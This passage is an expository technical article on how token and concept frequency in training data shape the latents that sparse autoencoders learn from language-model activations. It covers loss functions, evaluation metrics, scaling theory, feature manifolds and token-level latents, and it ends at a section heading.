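# How training data frequency shapes the features of sparse autoencoders

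## What a sparse autoencoder learns from, and three meanings of frequency

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It rewrites each snapshot of the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, has a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds to the sum. The latents and their directions form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. In good cases, a latent matches a recognisable property of text, such as being written in Arabic script or being a DNA sequence. Such a property is called a concept, whether or not any latent matches it. Whether a concept gets its own latent depends partly on how often it occurs in the text the SAE learns from.

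### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A transformer, the standard design, keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds to it. An activation vector is a copy of the residual stream at one position, taken after a given layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses vectors of 512 numbers from Pythia-70M, a small open model, and of 1,024 numbers from the larger Pythia-410M.

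*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that some of the features' directions must overlap. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are present at any one position.

An SAE is meant to undo this packing. Its dictionary has more directions than the vector has dimensions, often many times more, but the SAE can use only a few of them for any one vector.

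### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $x$ for an activation vector. The encoder turns it into a list $f$ of latent activations, one number per latent, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described in *Towards Monosemanticity*,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

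The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are what training adjusts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1\Big),$$

where $X$ is the set of training activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. The directions have length one for a reason that Cunningham and colleagues give: otherwise the SAE could lengthen the directions, shrink the activations to match, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

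The L1 penalty has an awkward side effect, since it also shrinks the activations of latents that ought to fire. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided it by fixing the number of active latents directly:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss no longer includes a sparsity penalty. This method was used to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. A later variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch, so some positions can use more latents than others.

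Training with either loss optimizes only for reconstruction and sparsity, averaged over $X$. Neither loss has a term for whether a latent makes sense to a reader or for how the language model later uses the vector. What the autoencoder learns therefore depends a good deal on what $X$ contains.

### One position, one example

Each element of $X$ is the activation vector at one token position, not a document, a sentence or a concept. Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million passages from The Pile, a large public text collection, took the vectors at 250 positions in each passage, and shuffled them so that every batch mixed many sources. They trained on about 8 billion of these 10 billion vectors. (Their vectors came from inside a layer of a one-layer transformer rather than from the residual stream, but the examples are counted the same way.) In *SAEBench*, a public benchmark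 for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs on 500 million positions each, also from The Pile.

A corpus therefore contributes to the loss in proportion to its token count. A megabyte of code supplies nearly twice as many examples as a megabyte of ordinary web text, since text from GitHub yields 0.44 tokens per byte and web text 0.23, according to the figures in *The Pile* (2021). Repeated documents count each time they appear, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that 66% of The Pile's documents are duplicates.

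Weighting every position equally doesn't give them quite equal influence, because squared error grows with the length of the vector. Gao and colleagues rescaled every vector to the same length before training. Karvonen and colleagues instead multiplied all vectors by the same constant, which preserves their relative lengths.

Token counts are extremely uneven. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. The word of rank $R$ makes up a share $P(R) \propto R^{-\alpha}$ of the text, with $\alpha$ close to 1. Punctuation also fits this pattern. Kulig, Kwapień and colleagues (2016), in *In narrative texts punctuation marks obey the same statistics as words*, counted words and punctuation marks together in a million-item sample of English novels. The sample contained 40,673 distinct items, and the comma was the most common, followed by "the" and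 the full stop.

The table shows what the law implies for a vocabulary of that size. The shares are illustrative because they are calculated with $\alpha = 1$ rather than counted, and the ranks in the last two rows are assumptions.

| Item | Rank | Share of positions | Occurrences in 500 million positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 1 | 8.9% | 45 million |
| "the" | 2 | 4.5% | 22 million |
| a mid-frequency noun, such as "window" | 1,000 (assumed) | 0.009% | 45,000 |
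| a rare technical term, such as "isotope" | 20,000 (assumed) | 0.0004% | 2,200 |

The frequency curve of real English is a little flatter than the pure law at the top ranks. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) reports that including punctuation brings Slavic languages very close to the law, but English and German still depart from it noticeably. The first two shares are therefore probably too high. The fit also depends on the unit counted. *Quantifying patterns of punctuation in modern Chinese prose* (2025) reports that Chinese words follow the law but single characters do not. Tokens are different from both, since a tokenizer may split a rare word into pieces that also occur in other words. Even with these deviations, one punctuation mark can supply thousands of times as many training examples as a technical term.

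### Token frequency, concept frequency and firing rate

"Frequency" has three meanings in this subject, and they can come apart.

Token frequency is the share of training positions at which a given token stands. Anyone with the text and the tokenizer can count it. Concept frequency is the share of training positions at which a given concept is present, and to measure it one needs some independent way of recognising the concept. Firing rate is the share of positions at which a latent is active. It requires a trained SAE and a sample of text to run it on, and a different sample may give a different answer. (Some papers call it feature density.)

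In the 4,096-latent SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined closely, a latent for Arabic script illustrates all three meanings of frequency. Arabic script is convenient to study because its letters occupy known blocks of Unicode. This let the researchers score each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic text than in the whole dataset. By that measure, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, which is the concept frequency, and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The firing rate can therefore be at most about 0.16% (0.13 divided by 0.81), and it would be that high only if the latent fired on every Arabic token.

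The latent doesn't fire on every Arabic token. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits some Arabic letters into two tokens. The latent typically fires only on the second token, and yet another latent fires on the first. A single letter can therefore add two positions to the concept frequency, one to each of two token frequencies, and one to this latent's firing rate.

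The 81% figure averages over strong and weak activations. Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic when the latent was barely active, compared with 98% when its activation exceeded 5. A firing rate counts every nonzero activation equally, so it may include many weak activations that have little to do with the concept. Unless someone has checked how much a latent's firing overlaps with its apparent concept, its firing rate is poor evidence of how common that concept is.

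The check is often hard to make. Simple computational tests can identify Arabic script and DNA sequences, but there is no such test for text about fantasy games, an example from the same paper, so its concept frequency depends on who or what labels the text.

### Four bodies of text

Each of these frequencies is relative to some body of text, and work with SAEs involves four.

The text that trained the language model determines which concepts the model represents at all, and the people who train the SAE usually cannot change it. The SAE is also shaped by the text used to train it. The same collection may serve both purposes, as The Pile did for Bricken and colleagues, but it affects the SAE differently in each role. To separate the two effects, the researchers shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents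 fired on a single token, and most of the others followed no rule the researchers could identify. The dictionary from the intact model was richer, so it reflected what the model had learned as well as the statistics of the text.

Researchers evaluate the SAE on a third body of text, and somebody later applies it to a fourth. *SAEBench* shows how much these texts can differ. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on The Pile in passages of up to 1,024 tokens. They measured sparsity and the effect on the model's predictions on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. Then they tested the SAEs on other material: product reviews, parliamentary proceedings, program code, and a corpus of hazardous biology whose contents they tried to make the model forget.

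A concept can be common in one of these bodies of text and rare in another. If the language model learned plenty of virology but the SAE's training text has hardly any, the model's activations represent the concepts, but the SAE trains on few examples of them. The reverse case is harder to fix, because if the language model never learned a concept, more SAE training text about it cannot supply the missing representation.

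### Measures of a trained SAE

Four measures recur in this literature.

**L0** is the average number of latents active per position, which equals the sum of all the latents' firing rates on the same text. An SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80 therefore has an average firing rate of about 0.12% per latent. Individual rates can vary widely, and some latents, called dead latents, never fire. Karvonen and colleagues treat an L0 of 20 to 200 as the usual range and tested values up to about 1,000.

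**Explained variance** is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, or, in the wording of *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), the fraction of variance that it preserves. With $\mu$ for the mean activation vector,

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\sum_x \lVert x - \mu\rVert_2^2}.$$

Gao and colleagues report the fraction on the right alone, as normalised error. A low normalised error need not mean that the SAE has kept what the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction anywhere after the first token barely changed the model's output.

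**Loss recovered** tests the model's behaviour directly. Replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model carry on, and see how well it still predicts the next token. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place and $H_0$ the loss when the activation is set to zero, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

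A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does no damage, and 0 means that it is no better than setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zero, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

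These three measures, like the training loss, are averages over positions, so an SAE could miss a concept present at one position in 100,000 and all three would hardly change.

The **automated interpretability score** works latent by latent. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of it; then, given only the description, a language model predicts which of some unseen passages will make the latent fire. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the version in *SAEBench* as

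$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m],$$

the share of $M$ passages on which the prediction $\hat{y}_m$ matches the truth $y_m$. Earlier papers used a correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a number from 2023 does not translate into one from 2025.

Karvonen and colleagues test each latent on ten random passages and four on which it fires, so the passages are not a natural sample of text. For a rare latent, a judge that always answered "no" would get ten out of fourteen right, or 71%, which makes scores in the eighties less impressive than they look. Weighting the passages by their natural frequency does not fix this. When Bricken and colleagues tried it, nearly all the weight fell on passages where the latent did not fire, which favoured descriptions of what a latent does not fire on.

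Overly broad descriptions can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every "stop" scored high for this latent under an earlier version of the method. Latents tied to a single token are especially easy to describe, and in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled-weights experiment, the median score was higher for the scrambled model than for the real one. Shi and colleagues report a similar, newer result, in which SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score is decent evidence that someone can describe when a latent fires, but much weaker evidence that training found a direction the model uses.

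## Why an average loss favours what is common

The L1 and TopK losses both average over token positions. If we group the terms of this average by context, each context's mean loss is weighted by the fraction of positions that context fills, so common contexts count for more than rare ones.

### The loss as a frequency-weighted sum

Divide the training positions into context classes, such as "comma after a place name" or "name of a particular disease", so that every position belongs to exactly one class $c$. Let $p_c$ be the share of positions in the class, $E_c$ the mean squared reconstruction error there, and $A_c$ the mean sum of latent activations. The L1 loss is then

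$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c p_c\,(E_c + \lambda A_c).$$

Now add a latent that fires only in class $c$, where it removes an amount of error $D_c$ and adds an activation $a_c$. The loss falls by

$$p_c\,(D_c - \lambda a_c).$$

The L1 penalty does not correct the imbalance, because the frequency multiplies the penalty as well as the error. A latent that fires at one position in a million is penalized only at those positions. TopK has no penalty, but a latent that fires takes one of the $k$ places at that position and pushes out another latent. $D_c$ is then the improvement minus the error added by pushing out the other latent, and $p_c$ multiplies it in the same way.

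Suppose, for illustration, that every activation vector has length one, and ignore the penalty. A latent that refines one kind of comma context, present at 1% of positions, reduces the error by 0.02 wherever it fires. This lowers the average loss by $0.01 \times 0.02 = 2 \times 10^{-4}$. A latent for a rare disease name, present at one position in a million, reduces the error by 0.5 wherever it fires, which lowers the average loss by $10^{-6} \times 0.5 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$. The disease latent removes 25 times as much error at each position where it fires, but its effect on the average loss is 400 times smaller.

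Better reconstruction of the disease name cannot close that gap. An SAE that outputs zero has an error of 1, so the disease latent can remove about 1 at most per occurrence, and it would have to remove 200 to match the comma latent. If the comma latent removed only 0.00005 of error at each comma, 400 times less than it does now, the two would reduce the average loss by the same amount.

### Frequency affects the rank of a latent, not the sign of its benefit

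None of this makes the disease latent harmful to the loss. Suppose that the SAE's residual, the part of the vector that it fails to reconstruct, has length $r$ and the same direction throughout a class. A new latent with that direction and activation $a$ reduces the squared error from $r^2$ to $(r-a)^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda a$. The net benefit per position is largest at $a = r - \lambda/2$, so the loss falls by

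$$p_c\left(r - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad\text{whenever } r > \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

Whether a latent lowers the average loss depends only on the residual and the sparsity penalty. The frequency of its feature in the training data affects how much it lowers the loss, and therefore how it ranks against the other latents that training could have produced.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a general condition of this kind for an idealised SAE whose latent activations can take any values, rather than being computed by an encoder. If a dictionary is locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it, adding a latent can lower the loss only if the residual at some position is longer than $\lambda/2$ (in the notation used here). One such position is enough, even among billions.

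Dorrell's figures for a public SAE of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, give a rough estimate of how often real residuals pass that test. The penalty used in training corresponds to a threshold of about 3% of an activation vector's length, measured from the mean vector. The SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical residual has about 37% of that length (the square root of 0.14), or about twelve times the threshold. On this estimate, almost any position has enough error left to justify another latent. The estimate is generous because a real encoder would also have to recognise the position from its activation vector, which may be impossible if the residual follows no pattern.

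With unlimited width, rank would stop mattering. Dorrell notes that the idealised problem then has an optimal solution with one latent per data point. If a vector needs two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing at the vector can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller total activation. For an SAE trained on 8 billion positions, that could mean 8 billion latents. Real SAEs have far fewer, and their training time and data are also limited. Each of these limits works against rare concepts for a different reason.

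### Limited width

If there is room for only $N$ latents, the best choice is the $N$ that lower the average loss most. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works this out for a simplified case in which each concept is either absent or present at full strength, and one latent is enough to represent it. Each occurrence of a concept adds 1 to the loss if the concept has no latent, and only the penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. A latent for concept $i$, which occurs with probability $p_i$, therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, every latent helps, and the optimal dictionary of width $N$ contains exactly the $N$ most frequent concepts.

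Suppose further that frequency falls with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Summing over the concepts that still lack a latent then gives an avoidable loss proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. Researchers observe this kind of power law when they train wider SAEs. If frequency is nearly inversely proportional to rank ($\alpha$ close to 0), reaching concepts ten times rarer takes about ten times as many latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it takes 4.6 times as many.

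The strict ordering by frequency assumes that every concept matters equally when present. In general the ordering follows $p_c D_c$, so a rare concept that the language model represents strongly can outrank a more common one that it represents weakly. The calculation also assumes that each latent represents a single concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular directions. Real SAEs violate both assumptions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Frequency still predicts fairly well which concepts a large SAE has learned, and a later section gives the measured thresholds.

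### Limited training time

An SAE with room for a rare concept still has to learn its direction, and gradient descent does this more slowly for rare concepts. Take a concept present at a share $\rho$ of positions, which adds the vector $\phi^*$ to the activation whenever it is present. Suppose that the SAE already detects the concept perfectly and only its decoder direction $\phi$ is wrong. At positions without the concept, the latent is silent and the decoder direction receives no gradient. Averaged over all positions, the gradient of half the squared error is therefore $\rho(\phi - \phi^*)$. Under gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, the error after time $t$ is

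$$\phi(t) - \phi^* = e^{-\eta\rho t}\,\big(\phi(0) - \phi^*\big).$$

The time needed to halve the error is proportional to $1/\rho$, so a concept that occurs at one position in a million takes 10,000 times as long as one that occurs at 1% of positions.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a version of this for a whole dictionary, in which latents fire together and their gradients mix. They hold the latent activations fixed and track the error along combinations of decoder directions that evolve independently. The slowest combination takes at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$ times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction, where $\rho_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest activation frequencies. If frequency falls with rank $i$ as $i^{-\alpha}$, this bound is $K^{\alpha}$ for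 a dictionary of $K$ latents. (Here $\alpha$ is the whole exponent, unlike in Michaud and colleagues' formula.) With 16,384 latents, the slowest combination takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest when $\alpha = 1$, and at least 128 times as long when $\alpha = 0.5$.

Most SAE training uses the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient, which tends to be smaller for rarely active latents. This reduces the imbalance only partly. The typical gradient size near the solution is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$, so dividing by it changes a learning speed proportional to $\rho$ into one proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$. In a simplified analysis of Adam, with known latent activations and a fixed normalisation, Vafaii and colleagues obtain a ratio of at least $K^{\alpha/2}$, which is 128 for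 16,384 latents and $\alpha = 1$. They also propose an optimiser that removes the frequency factor, which a later section covers.

These results compare learning speeds but do not establish how long training must last. They also leave out the encoder, which in practice has to learn at the same time. A latent with a poor decoder direction will often fire in the wrong places, which introduces errors into its gradients that the theorem excludes.

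An experiment in the same paper shows that an SAE can fail to recover the true concept directions even with adequate width and data. It uses SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations whose concepts and directions are known. The SAEs have 16,384 latents, as many as there are concepts. Concept frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%, so even the rarest concept occurs about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. Yet the directions learned by one BatchTopK SAE had an average alignment of only 0.53 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect.

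Slow learning is one possible cause of the shortfall. Another is that 16,384 directions must overlap in a space of 768 dimensions. Changes to the training procedure, including measures against dead latents and a different learning-rate schedule, raised the scores substantially with the same width and number of samples. At least part of the shortfall therefore came from the training procedure.

### Limited samples

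Even an optimiser that learned all directions equally fast would be limited by how often each one occurs in the data. A name that makes up one token in a million appears about 500 times in the 500 million positions *SAEBench* uses per SAE, and about 8,000 times in the 8 billion used by Bricken and colleagues. With batches of 4,096 positions, it appears in about one batch in 244.

Whether 500 occurrences are enough depends on how strongly the concept shows in the activation vector. Let $s$ be the length of the concept's contribution and $\sigma$ the length of everything else in the residual. If the rest varies independently between occurrences, averaging $n$ of them reduces its squared length to about $\sigma^2/n$. The average therefore points mainly along the concept once $n$ is well above $\sigma^2/s^2$. When the two contributions are equally strong, a few dozen occurrences are enough. If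 the concept accounts for 0.001 of the squared length and the rest for 0.5, $\sigma^2/s^2$ is 500, and a good estimate needs several thousand occurrences.

This calculation assumes that somebody has labelled the right positions. An SAE trains without such labels, so it has to learn what these few hundred vectors, scattered among hundreds of millions, have in common. The occurrences may also come from a handful of documents, some of them perhaps duplicates. A latent can then fit the shared subject or style of those documents instead of the disease.

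A second pass through the same text gives the optimiser more training steps but no new occurrences of a rare concept. In a single pass, the steps and the new occurrences run out together, so we can't tell from a poor latent for that concept which shortage was responsible.

### The parallel with imbalanced regression

The problem also occurs outside SAEs. Statisticians call regression, the prediction of a number or a vector, imbalanced when some target values are much more common than others in the training data. Suppose a model estimates people's ages from photographs, and nearly all the photographs show people in their thirties. The model can reach a low average error even if its guesses for the few people over eighty are far too young. Squared error favours this compromise when the model can't fit every case, because small improvements on the many common cases outweigh large errors on the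 few rare ones.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) describe an SAE as a regression model whose target is its own input, and note that the training text samples the possible targets very unevenly. In OpenWebText, they found many short token sequences that were more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary one. They also plotted the reconstruction error of a public GPT-2 small SAE on individual tokens against each token's frequency. In all three layers they examined, the error fell as frequency rose. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens, probably in part because common tokens also make up many of the pairs.

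An average loss should produce this pattern, but the plot alone doesn't prove that the loss is the cause. Rare tokens may differ in other ways, such as the length of their activation vectors, and the plotted error is not relative to that length.

The usual remedies for rare cases are harder to apply to an SAE. In the photograph example, every training case is labelled with an age, so one can count the cases at each age and give the rare ones more weight. For an SAE's training vectors, one can count only the tokens, and these counts can miss a rare concept that is expressed entirely in common words.

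### An error that averages over concepts

The usual measures of a trained SAE barely register a missing rare concept, because they too average over positions. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, propose an error measure that averages over concepts instead of positions. It requires artificial data with a known dictionary. They pair each true direction with a learned one, using the one-to-one matching that gives the best overall similarity. For concept $j$, let $I_j$ be the set of samples that contain it, $c^*_{ij}$ its true contribution to sample $i$, and $\hat{c}_{ij}$ the contribution of the matching latent. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the measure is

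$$r_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_j} \lVert c^*_{ij} - \hat{c}_{ij} \rVert_2^2}{\sum_{i \in I_j} \lVert c^*_{ij} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{frequency-invariant error} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j ,$$

where $m$ is the number of concepts that occur in the data. A perfectly reconstructed concept has $r_j = 0$, and one whose latent never fires has $r_j = 1$. With 1,000 concepts, missing one entirely adds 0.001 to the error, regardless of whether it occurs in every tenth sample or every millionth.

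Wang and colleagues tried the measure on a small artificial problem. Each of 50,000 samples was a vector of 16 numbers made from 3 of 32 possible directions. The frequencies of the directions followed Zipf's law, and the researchers varied its exponent so that the frequencies ranged from nearly equal to strongly unequal. They trained several kinds of SAE with five random seeds each, including their own ordered SAE, which arranges its latents in a fixed order and learns to reconstruct each sample from the first few latents and from progressively larger groups that start with the first.

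When frequencies were nearly equal, the TopK SAE and the ordered SAE both recovered the true directions well, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), even though the ordered SAE had a higher ordinary reconstruction error. Across SAE types and exponents, the frequency-invariant error tracked how well the SAEs recovered the true directions much better than the ordinary error did. SAE types with similar frequency-invariant errors recovered the directions about equally well, even if their ordinary errors differed.

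A second artificial problem in the same paper had 100 directions in 80 dimensions and a Zipf exponent of 1.2. A standard SAE with a fixed number of active latents recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.48, although it had a latent available for each one. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the input on their own, had a higher reconstruction error (0.034 against 0.026) but slightly better recovery (0.50). The ordered SAE had both the lowest error (0.007) and the best recovery (0.81), which surprised the researchers and shows that low error and good recovery don't always conflict.

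The measure is computed only on samples that contain the concept, so it doesn't directly penalise a latent that also fires on other samples. If several latents share a concept and together reconstruct it perfectly, the concept can still score badly, because the matching counts only one of them. The main obstacle to using the measure is that it requires the true concepts and their contributions, which nobody has for a language model. The closest substitute is to choose concepts that can be recognised independently and report the error for each, but this leaves out any concept that nobody thought to include.

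### New concepts or finer cover of common ones

Making a sparse autoencoder wider may add few latents for rarer concepts, because some concepts may have room for many latents and a common one could take most of the additional width. If one latent were enough for each concept, every additional latent would go to the next most common concept, and a wide enough autoencoder would eventually cover the rarer ones.

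Michaud and colleagues study this possibility for feature manifolds, which are concepts that vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. A language model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct any point on a circle. But when they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. The extra latents divided the circle into ever narrower arcs.

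Extra latents lower the loss mostly by reducing the L1 penalty. A point between two latents needs some of each, and their activations add up to more than the single activation of a latent pointing straight at it. If the latents are evenly spaced and reconstruct a circle of radius one exactly, the average total activation is 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. Besides failing to correct the imbalance, the L1 penalty therefore makes extra latents for common concepts more useful.

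Suppose the circle is present at 1% of positions and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a value from Michaud and colleagues' experiments. The 24th latent on the circle then lowers the loss by about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the same as a latent for the disease name. An optimal dictionary would therefore include about two dozen latents for the circle before including one for the disease name. If the circle were present at 10% of positions, it would include about fifty for the circle first.

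For the general case, Michaud and colleagues assume that a concept's loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when it has $n_i$ latents. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping for a long time, and a large $\beta$ means that a few capture nearly all the benefit. Minimising $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta}$ for a fixed total number of latents gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

A concept that is 10,000 times as common as another gets 100 times as many latents when $\beta = 1$, and about 6,400 times as many when $\beta = 0.05$.

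How many concepts a growing dictionary covers depends on whether $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, which measures how steeply concept frequency falls with rank. If $\beta > \alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the number of concepts covered per latent shrinks towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times the width yields five times as many concepts. One such manifold can be enough to cause this slower growth. In a simulation where only the most frequent concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million concepts.

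As the researchers say, it is unresolved whether real SAEs are in this regime. They took two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, and ranked each one's latents by firing rate. The rate fell with rank to the power of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in the other, so they suggest that $\alpha$ may lie between 0.5 and 0.7. But they define the power as $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes would actually make $\alpha$ negative, which is outside the range the model covers. Firing rates are also a doubtful guide to concept frequencies, and dividing a manifold among many latents would change those rates.

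The value of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. For points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. The second case is probably closer to real activations, where a concept can be present more or less strongly. The researchers consider this case the best argument against the problem.

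Dorrell argues that finer splitting continues until every direction in the data has its own latent, but his argument allows the SAE to choose activations freely. A real encoder compares a weighted sum with a threshold. This can pick out a narrow arc on a circle of fixed radius. If the radius varies, though, a strong activation somewhat outside the arc can pass the same threshold as a weak one at its centre. This may be why the trained SAEs stopped dividing the manifold.

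Evidence from trained dictionaries is limited. If many latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions should be almost identical. Michaud and colleagues looked for such near-duplicates in Gemma Scope SAEs and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead. This is evidence against crowding on simple curves such as circles. It is weaker evidence against crowding on manifolds with many dimensions, where thousands of latents can fit without being nearly parallel.

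In another test, Wang and colleagues took latents from a dictionary of 65,536 and inserted them one at a time into a dictionary of 4,096. A latent that lowers the error carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises it duplicates something already there. For BatchTopK SAEs, 73.8% of the inserted latents lowered the error and 21.2% raised it. Most of the additional width therefore went to information that the smaller dictionary had missed. That information need not concern rare concepts, though, because a latent that separates two kinds of comma context can also lower the error.

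## How common tokens and short phrases fill the dictionary

If an average loss favours common patterns, a trained dictionary should have many latents for common tokens and short phrases. Dooms and Wilhelm found such latents in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents per layer. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). The two groups must overlap, since a latent for "of" also helps reconstruct "of the".

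### Testing latents with one token at a time

The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at these percentages. Its closest measurement comes from layer 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers. The researchers ran the model on single tokens, preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and found that about 76% of the latents fired on at least one token. They then checked how well these responses predicted the tokens that activate each latent. For 39% of the latents that fired, the token with the strongest response was a match, and for 66% at least one of the tokens was. Those groups make up 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. An estimate of about 40% for single tokens is therefore reasonable, but the paper gives no similar breakdown for bigrams.

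Dooms and Wilhelm also sorted the first 21 latents of the layer 8 SAE by hand. Nine fired on one token, such as "in", "told", "recipe" or the fragment "Ste". Four more fired on a small family of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and three on a family of bigrams, such as the "s" in "20s". Only two seemed to depend entirely on text further back. The sample is tiny and they already had a hypothesis, but they took the latents in order instead of picking them.

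Some latents in layer 8 responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. These latents tended to have more interesting meanings.

### How much of an activation comes from the last few tokens

A latent for a token removes a lot of error only if that token accounts for much of the activation vector. To measure this, Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of a passage with the vector the model produces from only the last few tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were usually enough for a good approximation at every layer.

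They measured this with cosine similarity, which can be misleading because a model's activation vectors often share a large common component. In a second test, less vulnerable to that problem, the researchers took the vector at the end of each of 38,000 passages and found the nearest vector among those the model produces for single tokens without context. More than 20% of the time, the nearest vector belonged to the passage's own last token, or to a variant that differed only in capitals or spacing. This held at every layer they tested, even in Gemma 2B, where a random guess would almost never be right because the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

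Dooms and Wilhelm point out that the model predicts the next token much less well from the shortened text, so a vector can be close to the original and still lack information the model uses to predict the next token. But squared error rewards closeness. A latent's rank depends on how often it is present and how much error it removes, and token identity does well on both. As the previous section described, the SAEs in RES-JB reconstruct common tokens more accurately, and they also use fewer latents to do it. The most common tokens tend to have latents to themselves, while less common tokens share a latent with others of similar meaning.

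The estimates of how many latents track single tokens and bigrams come from one 124-million-parameter model, released in 2019, and one family of SAEs. For larger SAEs, Dooms and Wilhelm cite Gao and colleagues, who found that latents fell into two clusters. The smaller cluster, about a quarter of the latents, fired more strongly on select tokens. This result suggests a similar pattern in larger SAEs, but it doesn't directly measure how many latents track single tokens or bigrams.

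### A stricter definition and a much smaller count

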